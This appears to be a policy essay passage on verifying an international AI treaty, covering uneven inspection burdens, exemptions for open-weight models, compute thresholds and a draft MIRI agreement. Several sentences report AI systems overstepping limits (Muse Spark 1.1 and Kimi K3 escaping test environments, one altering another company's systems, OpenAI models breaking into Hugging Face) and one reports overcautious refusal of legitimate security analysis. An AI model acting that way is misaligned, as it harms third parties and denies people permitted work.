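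The offers placed a few plants under the same procedure and showed a willingness to share the burden. That was enough to help the treaty succeed, which suggests that governments may tolerate an uneven burden if their rivals visibly bear part of it. The parallel with AI is only partial, because an AI treaty between the United States and China would presumably bind both countries from the start. Any unevenness would then come from differences between their developers rather than from the treaty's wording.

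### The biological weapons protocol

The United States reacted differently when it expected to carry the heaviest burden itself. Negotiators had worked since 1995 on a protocol that would add declarations and visits to the Biological Weapons Convention. In July 2001, the American ambassador Donald Mahley told them that his government would not support the protocol, even with changes (*Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*, 2001).

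Several of Mahley's arguments were about who would bear the burden. The United States had the largest biodefence programme of any participant, so it had the most military secrets at risk. Its companies could also lose secrets through details that look harmless. A factory's capacity reveals how large a market the company expects, and the arrangement of ordinary equipment can reveal what makes the process efficient. Mahley doubted that the protocol's protections could stop an inspector from inferring these secrets.

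He also argued that most visits would be in the countries least likely to build biological weapons, because those countries had most of the laboratories. If he was right, the protocol would have failed the test that a heavier burden should match a greater risk, because visits would have depended on the size of a country's industry instead of the grounds for suspicion. An AI treaty that allocated inspections by the number of chips could have the same flaw, although having many chips is better evidence of the ability to train a dangerous model than having a large drug industry is of a weapons programme.

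Mahley quoted another delegation that wanted to remove the protections for business secrets because they concerned "only a few advanced countries". Countries with few business secrets at risk had little reason to bargain for those protections. Most members of a worldwide AI treaty would be in the same position, because few countries have a leading AI developer.

The burden was only part of the American case. Mahley also thought the visits would almost never catch a cheat, because thousands or even tens of thousands of American facilities could be relevant. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) mentions both the fear for commercial secrets and the doubt that the protocol would work. The doubt strengthens the objection about burden, since even a modest burden is hard to accept if the check achieves nothing.

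Other governments judged the same text differently. Whitehair and Brugger report in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* that, according to an official close to the talks, the United States was the only country that did not support the protocol. Secretary of State Colin Powell said that the Clinton administration would probably have rejected it too. Elisa Harris, who had coordinated Clinton's policy on biological weapons, replied that the administration would have embraced it. In *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001) called the rejection a huge mistake based on illogical assessments. The protocol may well have burdened the United States most, but deciding whether that burden was too heavy was partly a political choice.

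### When the burden follows national borders

Closed developers are increasingly American and open-weight developers increasingly Chinese. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) reports that the model ranked third on an independent index, behind two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Moonshot has since published the full weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to People's Daily Online's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026).

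The companies also earn money differently. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Chinmayi Sharma, 2026) describes a Chinese strategy of giving away the weights and selling the technology around them. This probably earns less than selling access to closed models. An investor quoted in Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Models Gain Ground Overseas as Open Source Challenges US Rivals* (2026) does not expect Chinese developers to match their American rivals' revenue.

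If each country had three companies like the ones in the invented example, inspections would cost the American companies $480 million a year, or 0.27 per cent of their revenue, and the Chinese companies $75 million, or 12.5 per cent of theirs. Each delegation could therefore use an accurate figure to argue that the treaty discriminated against its own companies.

Which developers are burdened more also depends on the check. Putting secret weights into a sealed machine mostly burdens American laboratories. Counting chips or sampling training data could hurt Chinese developers more, because inspectors might find smuggled hardware or evidence of distillation. If American negotiators proposed chip counts as the least intrusive option, Chinese negotiators could reasonably see those counts as the check most likely to lead to sanctions.

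A leak to a rival can matter more than the market value of the leaked information suggests. If Moonshot obtained Anthropic's training recipe, Anthropic would lose an advantage and Moonshot would gain one. American laboratories would gain less from a leak at Moonshot because they can already study its published weights.

A developer's country only partly predicts its business model. Several American companies publish the weights of some of their models, and Alibaba showed a preview of Qwen3.8 while the weights were still secret, so it had the same reasons as a closed developer to fear a leak. A treaty that distinguished between American and Chinese developers would therefore misclassify some companies in both countries.

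Each government would also weigh things other than verification. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. A cap that froze the present ranking would do that, so Beijing might refuse it however light the checks were. It might instead accept heavier checks in return for limits that let Chinese developers catch up.

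### What could make the burden more even

Sharing the costs of access would help small developers most. In the invented example, the two companies pay $40 million between them. If they split this in proportion to revenue, the closed laboratory would pay about $39.9 million and the open-weight firm about $130,000. The firm's total cost, including leak losses, would fall from 12.5 to 2.6 per cent of its revenue, while the laboratory's would rise only from 0.27 to 0.30 per cent. If leak losses also fell tenfold, the totals would be about 0.3 per cent for the firm and 0.1 per cent for the laboratory.

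The drawback is that the richest developers would pay for almost the entire inspectorate. The IAEA has had a similar problem with voluntary contributions from a few rich countries, and Hibbs quotes a member of its board who thought these contributions challenged the agency's "impartiality and independence". A fixed levy that developers paid through their governments would give them less influence than donations would. Hibbs also mentions charging each state according to the work its inspections require. For AI, this would be hard on cloud companies, whose customers run varied jobs that verifiers would need a lot of time to explain.

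However the costs are divided, the chance of a leak stays the same, but the treaty could reduce it by allowing different procedures that provide equal assurance. This would require a common standard, like the IAEA's aim of promptly detecting the diversion of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material. An AI treaty might require a 95 per cent chance of detecting an undeclared run of 10²⁵ FLOP within 90 days. A fully open developer could then let outsiders re-run its published training, a closed laboratory could use a mutually trusted cluster, and a cloud company could limit the bandwidth between groups of chips.

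This flexibility has a precedent in the IAEA, where what a country must report depends on the type of agreement it has signed. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) proposes that developers or data-centre operators submit confidential lists of their hardware to a central authority. Such lists could be a common starting point before the procedures diverged. Krawec rates the idea's feasibility as low for now because no authority exists to receive the lists.

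It is also difficult to show that different procedures provide equal assurance. Nobody can yet reliably estimate how often most AI verification methods would catch a determined cheat, so a government has little reason to believe that a different procedure for its rival's developers is equally strict. Using the same procedure for everyone may be easier to trust, even if it is less fair.

Reciprocal inspections give each side some protection, because a country that abuses its access has to expect the same in return. But they work only while both sides cooperate. Under New START, the American-Russian treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, Russia stopped inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation in February 2023. The United States then revoked the Russian inspectors' visas. Both countries said they would still respect the limits on warheads, but Wasil and colleagues note that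 the lack of inspections made this harder to confirm.

Under a reciprocal treaty, each country would receive the same number of inspections, but one could have more to lose from each visit. Ten Chinese inspections of Anthropic could reveal far more valuable weights than ten American inspections of Moonshot. A treaty could compensate by applying different checks to each country. American laboratories could accept tests of their secret models in sealed machines, while Chinese developers could accept chip counts with a guarantee that nobody would use the serial numbers to enforce export controls. Both countries would then carry a meaningful burden, though the burdens would never be exactly equal.

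Such a bargain can cover commercial secrets because governments can trade one loss for another. They are more likely to demand exclusions for military secrets, as the United States and Britain did in 1967.

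## Who gets an easy path to compliance, and how rules could close it

A developer has an easy path if it can satisfy a rule with little effort or expense and the verifier learns little as a result. Easy compliance is fine when it gives the verifier strong evidence. For example, the Allen Institute could very easily prove the size of an OLMo training run by letting outsiders re-run parts of it. But if a treaty excused everyone who publishes weights from accounting for their computing, an open-weight developer could comply without giving the verifier any new information about the run.

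One test of an easy path to compliance is whether a developer that had broken the rule could offer the same evidence just as easily. Someone who re-ran OLMo's training could expose a false claim about it. Under the exemption, honest developers and violators would both hand over nothing, so a verifier that put the chance of a violation at 10 per cent beforehand would have no reason to change that estimate.

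A developer on an easy path to compliance may be following the rules exactly as written. In that case, the fault lies in how the rules were drafted, and better inspection equipment won't fix it.

### Exemptions in Europe and the United States

The EU's AI Act regulates open-source models more lightly than closed ones. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) notes that the Act exempts them from disclosure and documentation requirements unless the developer charges for the model. To qualify under Article 53, the developer must release the model under a licence that lets others use, change and share it, and must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The developer then does not have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or an information package for companies that build on the model,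 but still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data.

The EU AI Act's open-source exemption does not apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers of such models must test them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models from theft, whether or not they publish the weights. The exemption therefore excludes the models that a treaty would most likely cover.

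The weak point is the threshold, because a developer has to notify the European Commission when its model passes it, and so does the first calculation itself. The technical documentation would include the amount of computing used in training, but a developer that believes it is exempt does not have to write any. Published weights alone would not show how much computing was used. The Commission can request the figures or classify a model on its own initiative, but this makes the path to compliance harder only if the Commission has some reason to ask.

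The definition of "open source" also determines how much evidence the public gets. Qiu and colleagues contrast the EU's approach with a Singaporean framework under which an open-source model is expected to come with all the code, documentation and data needed to retrain it from scratch. If an exemption required this, verifiers would still have plenty to examine. A 2023 American bill mentioned a possible exemption for open-source models but didn't define them.

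The Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them. Because the exclusion depends on how a system is used, a defence contractor that sells the same system to a bank has to comply for the bank's version, but the Act requires no evidence for the military version. That is understandable in a product safety law, since the EU leaves national security to its member states. In a treaty between military rivals, the same clause would exempt the work that each side most wants to know about.

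In January 2025, the US Bureau of Industry and Security issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, an export rule that introduced controls on sending the weights of certain advanced closed models abroad. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, the controls began at 10²⁶ training operations but exempted both models whose weights were widely available and any closed model less powerful than the best open one. The National Law Review explains that the control level could therefore "float upwards" as developers published larger models.

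Suppose the largest published model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train. A company could then have exported the secret weights of a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶, twice the original threshold, without a licence, because someone else had published a larger model. Retrained versions of open models had a separate limit. According to the National Law Review, it was 2.5 × 10²⁵ additional operations or a quarter of the largest open model's total, whichever was higher. In this example, a developer could have added up to 7.5 × 10²⁵ operations to a published model without a licence.

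The exemption was fairly sensible for an export control, because the rule was meant to keep powerful weights away from rivals, and a licence can't protect something a rival can already download. But if a safety treaty copied the clause, the closed model in the example would escape testing because a different model was public, and nobody would know whether the closed one was dangerous.

Companies were due to comply with the rule from 15 May 2025, but two days earlier the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and intended to rescind it. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reports that the department sent a replacement to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March. In May, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, found that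 the rule remained legally in effect because the department had not finished repealing it. The law firm Pillsbury notes that exporters must therefore judge the risk themselves, since the government has five years to bring a case.

### Staying just under a threshold

A threshold can make the last few operations of a training run very expensive. Suppose duties costing $5 million apply above 10²⁵ FLOP, and a developer plans a run of 1.01 × 10²⁵. At an invented price of $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $14 million. The developer could cut it by just over 1 per cent, avoid the $5 million and get almost the same model. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) calls this kind of boundary a "regulatory cliff" and notes that open models have already passed the EU's. The cliff evidently doesn't deter every developer, but it is unclear how many others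 plan their runs to stay below the threshold.

If a rule is meant to limit the size of training runs, a developer that stays just under the limit has complied as intended. Staying just under it becomes an easy path to compliance in two situations.

A developer could exceed a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP undetected if the verifier can't measure a run's total compute precisely. If the true total may be up to 10 per cent above the estimate, a run measured at 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP could really be 1.045 × 10²⁵. The treaty could allow for this error by requiring closer checks from 9 × 10²⁴, since a run measured below that would be under the limit even in the worst case.

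Compliance also becomes easy when a compute limit no longer tracks the danger. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold every year. At that rate, after two years a run just under 10²⁵ FLOP would produce what had previously taken 9 × 10²⁵. The developer would still be complying, and the verifier would still be right about the size of the run, but the model could be one the treaty was meant to prevent.

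The draft deals with this by letting its technical body propose lower thresholds. In an emergency, the head of that body can change them immediately for 30 days, after which the United States and China must approve the change. The draft also uses tiers instead of a single cutoff. Developers need no permission below 10²² FLOP, must report a run and obtain approval between 10²² and 10²⁴, and may not train above 10²⁴. Because reporting begins at a hundredth of the limit, a developer just under the limit is already closely monitored.

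Some of the definitions close loopholes. A "training run" includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers must count operations by whichever of two methods gives the higher total, so they gain nothing by using lower-precision arithmetic. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s must be in a declared facility, and states may not break up clusters to get below that threshold. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a developer that stayed under the chip threshold could do little that the training limits forbid.

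The draft sets its limits for each run but does not say whether successive runs on the same model count together. Inspectors would see the whole sequence if every run were above the reporting level, but a final treaty should say how to add up the runs.

Thresholds written in words can be even easier to stay under than numerical ones, which developers and officials can at least measure. To qualify for the American government's review, a new model must have "state-of-the-art" hacking abilities, and developers may disagree with officials about what that means.

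### Publishing weights to leave a regulated class

If a rule covers only closed models, a developer can avoid it by publishing the weights. Meta may do this unintentionally, since its Muse Spark 1.1 is closed but it plans to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. During a security test, version 1.1 got onto the internet through a contractor's mistake and altered another company's systems. MacCarthy (2026) argues in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that it makes no sense to exempt version 1.2 from testing that version 1.1 would face.

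Publishing weights differs from other routes to exemption because the developer can't reverse it. A company that trims a training run to avoid a threshold can train a larger model next year. Published weights can't be withdrawn, even if the company keeps its next model closed, and Özcan and colleagues write that open-weight models have "no undo button". If the model turns out to be dangerous, the regulator can put it back in the regulated class, but there will be no secret weights left to control. Exempting models with published weights therefore gives developers a reason to take an irreversible step before anyone has checked whether it is safe.

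Few companies would publish their most valuable model just to avoid inspections. The closed laboratory in the earlier example earned $60 billion a year and expected inspections to cost $160 million. A company whose model earns little would lose much less by publishing it.

### A model of how developers choose their openness

Qiu and colleagues analyse this choice as a game between two players. The generalist has built a general-purpose model, and the specialist can adapt it for a particular use, such as reading medical records. A regulator has already announced how open a model must be to qualify as open source, and developers whose models fall short must pay to meet the duties on closed models.

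The game then has three steps:

1. The players agree on how to divide the revenue.
2. The generalist chooses how open the model will be, on a scale from just above 0 (closed) to 1 (everything public). At exactly 0 it does not release the model.
3. The specialist decides how much to spend on improving it.

With simplified letters, the generalist's payoff is:

(gw + s(1 − w))A₁ − wA₀ − c(1 − w)A₁ − R

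Here w is the model's openness, A₀ is its performance before the specialist's work and A₁ is its performance afterwards. s is the generalist's agreed share of the revenue, which it can collect only to the extent that the model is closed. Openness instead brings a gain in reputation, g. Documenting and releasing the model costs more as it becomes more open, while the cost of running it for customers, c, falls because they run it themselves. R is the cost of the duties on closed models, which the generalist pays only if w is below the regulator's threshold.

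The specialist finds an open model cheaper to improve. Its best choice is:

A₁ = A₀ + w(1 − s(1 − w) − cw)/2

If the model is almost closed, w is close to zero and the specialist improves it hardly at all.

The following example uses these formulas with a threshold of 0.2, an equal split of the revenue, g = 0.1 and c = 0.01. In the full game the players bargain over the split, but the example fixes it to keep the arithmetic simple.

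| | Weak model (A₀ = 0.1) | Strong model (A₀ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff if closed, before R | 0.049 | 0.490 |
| Payoff if just open enough | 0.046 | 0.237 |
| R at which opening becomes worthwhile | 0.003 | 0.253 |
| That R as a share of the closed payoff | 6% | 52% |

Owners of weak models will open them to avoid even fairly light duties. The owner of the strong model would rather pay, unless the duties take more than half its earnings. This fits the pattern Qiu and colleagues find in real releases, where the best models tend to be more closed.

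The paper describes several possible effects of regulation. If the duties cost less than opening the model would, the generalist pays them and stays closed. Both players can then end up worse off, and the public doesn't get a more open model. If the duties and the threshold are both too high, the generalist may withdraw the model. If the model is weak, regulation can leave both players better off because the specialist improves it so much. If it is strong, regulation can at most move money from the generalist to the specialist.

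This is a concern for a treaty because heavier checks on closed models make publication attractive to the owners of stronger models. In the example, duties of 0.1 would lead only the weak model's owner to publish, but duties of 0.3 would lead both owners to publish. A government that tightened inspections of closed laboratories while exempting open models could therefore lead developers to release more capable weights.

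The game leaves out much of what a verifier cares about. It treats more openness and better performance as good in themselves, though Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that a real regulator would also have to consider safety. It has no competition between several generalists, so nobody publishes a model to undercut a rival. It puts openness on a single scale, although publishing weights and publishing training data provide very different evidence. It ends after one release, so players never face the later consequences of an irreversible choice. Everyone can also see how open the model is, so no one needs a verifier. The result is good evidence that an exemption can change what developers publish, but not of how many developers would change or how much harm would follow.

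### The 2026 dispute over government review

The American review of new models created an exemption for open models. On 4 August the White House presented companies with a framework for the voluntary tests under the June executive order. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* that it would leave open models out. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), relaying American press reports, says that companies are to submit only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities. Open models might still face a review later if their abilities increased sharply.

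Hess (2026) reported in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that the White House had no plans to publish the framework, and it was still unpublished in October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, listed which models the framework covers among the open questions. It is especially unclear whether Chinese open models are exempt. Hess and Xinhua describe an exemption for American open models, while MacCarthy believes that it includes Chinese ones too.

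MacCarthy wants the review to cover open models because they can misbehave in the same ways as closed ones. Moonshot's Kimi K3, for instance, escaped from its test environment, though it did not break into anyone else's systems. He regards publishing weights as a separate business decision that shouldn't affect a company's duty to reduce risks.

Critics say that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because users can remove them, sometimes within minutes. MacCarthy replies that fine-tuning can also remove safeguards from closed models. This is only partly convincing, because the developer of a closed model controls access to fine-tuning and can stop offering it. A better reply is that examiners should test the open model with its safeguards removed.

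MacCarthy also responds to the other objection, that nobody can enforce a ban on a file people have already copied. He argues that most users get models from platforms such as Hugging Face or run them on large cloud services, which American law can reach. A ban would not stop everyone, but it would make a dangerous model much harder for ordinary companies to use. He accepts that foreign facilities are a problem and wants cooperation with China to address it. He thinks the exemption weakens the American position in talks with China, because the US could have offered access to its market in return for China accepting safety checks.

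Defenders of open models fear that rules written around closed companies will entrench those companies. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that penalising open-weight systems would favour closed ones and leave leadership in open models to other countries. It also gives an example of how open models can help security. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's models, which refused much of the work because it resembled hacking. Hugging Face finished the analysis with help from an open Chinese model.

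AI Frontiers makes the most specific argument about compliance burden, which is that closed developers can handle licences, export controls and uncertain liability more easily because they control who uses their models. An open-weight developer could be held responsible for what strangers do with a model it no longer controls. AI Frontiers wrote this a year before the American framework existed, and Brookings does not discuss the review itself, so neither is a direct answer to MacCarthy.

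Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) reproduces a letter signed in July by more than 200 companies and organisations, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. The signatories warn against "premature restrictions on open models" but concede that developers lose control of weights once they release them. They may be right about competition, but many of them sell chips, cloud services or products built on open models, so they have a commercial interest in keeping those models plentiful.

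The two sides disagree less about testing than this suggests. AI Frontiers accepts that governments could require outside evaluations before release, along with a written explanation of the decision to publish, and calls such duties "relatively straightforward". The industry letter also supports rigorous evaluation. Their main disagreement is over what should happen when a model fails. MacCarthy wants a ban. A closed developer could add a filter, restrict access and sell the model after a delay, but an open-weight developer might have no comparable remedy and could have to abandon its model, because users could remove the filter.

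That is a heavier burden for open-weight developers, but it reflects a difference in risk, because a closed company can still stop people from using a dangerous ability. Cost is a stronger argument for special treatment, but the government could pay for a small firm's test instead of exempting the firm.

Officials can still download and test exempt open models after release, as Loke and Casper's proposal for cooperation with China assumes. But by then it is too late to keep the weights secret. The exemption also gives open-weight developers a time advantage. If a closed developer waits 30 days for review and an open-weight developer does not wait, an open model that would have been released four months after the closed one is released only three months after it.

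### Duties tied to activities and stages

A rule could avoid sorting companies into types by attaching each duty to something that a developer does. The division might look like this:

| Activity | Duty | Who has it | What changes if the weights become public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training above a set size | Declare the run and account for the chips | Whoever trains the model and whoever owns the chips | Nothing |
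| Releasing a model | Pass a test first | Whoever releases it | Nothing, because the test comes first |
| Retraining an existing model on a large scale | Declare the additional computing | Whoever retrains it | More people may have the duty |
| Running a model for others | Keep the agreed safeguards in place | Whoever operates the service | The duty extends to everyone who hosts a copy |

Part of this already exists in the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. Özcan and colleagues report that the Code advises developers of both open and closed models to adopt core safety measures before release. Because developers can't easily monitor an open model after release, the Code encourages open-model developers to focus on pre-release safeguards, documentation and warnings to users.

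A check before release would stop developers from gaining easier compliance by publishing a model's weights, since they would have to pass the test before they could change category. Testers should assess every model by what a user could make it do in the form the developer plans to release, although the procedure would differ. They would test a closed model with its filters and account checks in place, and retrain an open one to see what it could then do.

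A check before release would expose an open-weight developer's weights while they were still secret. If the developer planned to publish them 30 days later, a leak would deprive it of at most 30 days of secrecy, whereas a closed laboratory could lose an advantage it expected to keep for as long as it sold the model. The open-weight developer might lose more from the delay caused by the check than from a leak.

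Rules on training compute should apply whether or not a developer later publishes its model's weights, because publication doesn't change how much compute the training used. If DeepSeek and OpenAI each trained a model with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, both would have exceeded a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, even if DeepSeek then released its weights.

Rules that apply whether or not a developer publishes its model could still accept public evidence of compliance. The developers of OLMo could use their published material to prove the size of a run, while a company that published only weights would have to justify its token count in some other way. Even with published evidence, a verifier would still need to account for the chips.

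Regulating activities also requires thresholds, so this approach does nothing about developers that stay just below them. Duties after release are also hard to enforce once thousands of people have copies of a model. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. For a very large model, one chokepoint could be the cloud companies with enough chips to run it, but there is no similar chokepoint for a small model that runs on a home computer.

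Military work is even harder to verify. A rule about training would formally cover an army's training runs, but letting the state inspect itself could give foreign verifiers as little assurance as exempting it would. The treaty would have to specify what those verifiers receive from a secret site.

### How the MIRI draft treats these cases

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* applies its training limits to every state that joins and every organisation on its territory, including those that publish their model weights. The limits are far stricter than most governments would now accept, but the same wording would work with higher limits.

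The draft also covers models that developers published before the agreement. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already used more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and many of their weights were public. The draft concedes that nobody can stop people from using those, but it forbids anyone to add more than 10²³ FLOP of training to an older model. Below 10²² FLOP, people can adapt older models without permission. The American export rule would have allowed additional training of at least 250 times the draft's 10²³ FLOP limit before it controlled a retrained open model.

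The technical body may allow exceptions for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, including for training runs above the ban's threshold. A developer could describe a general-purpose model as a medical one to get an exception. The draft reduces that risk by letting either the United States or China veto an exception and by keeping runs above the threshold under oversight, so exempt developers must still provide evidence.

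The draft also covers military and intelligence sites, but it allows different methods for sensitive facilities, such as more automated monitoring and less access for foreign inspectors. It acknowledges that some agencies may want no monitoring at all, and that other participants may regard different procedures as unfair. If the technical body concludes that its methods cannot show what a facility's chips are doing, the owner has to switch them off, which on paper removes the benefit of being hard to inspect.

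The weakness is that the United States and China can each veto the technical body's decisions, and both must agree to any inspection of a suspected secret site. As written, either could block an order to switch off its own military chips or refuse an inspection on its own territory. Other members would have no such protection unless they joined the council that holds the vetoes.

The other power would notice a veto and could treat it as a warning, use its own intelligence services or leave the agreement. This makes the path politically risky for the two strongest states. But a veto would still let them remain formally in compliance while giving the verifier almost no assurance, and rewriting the rules for developers would not close that path.
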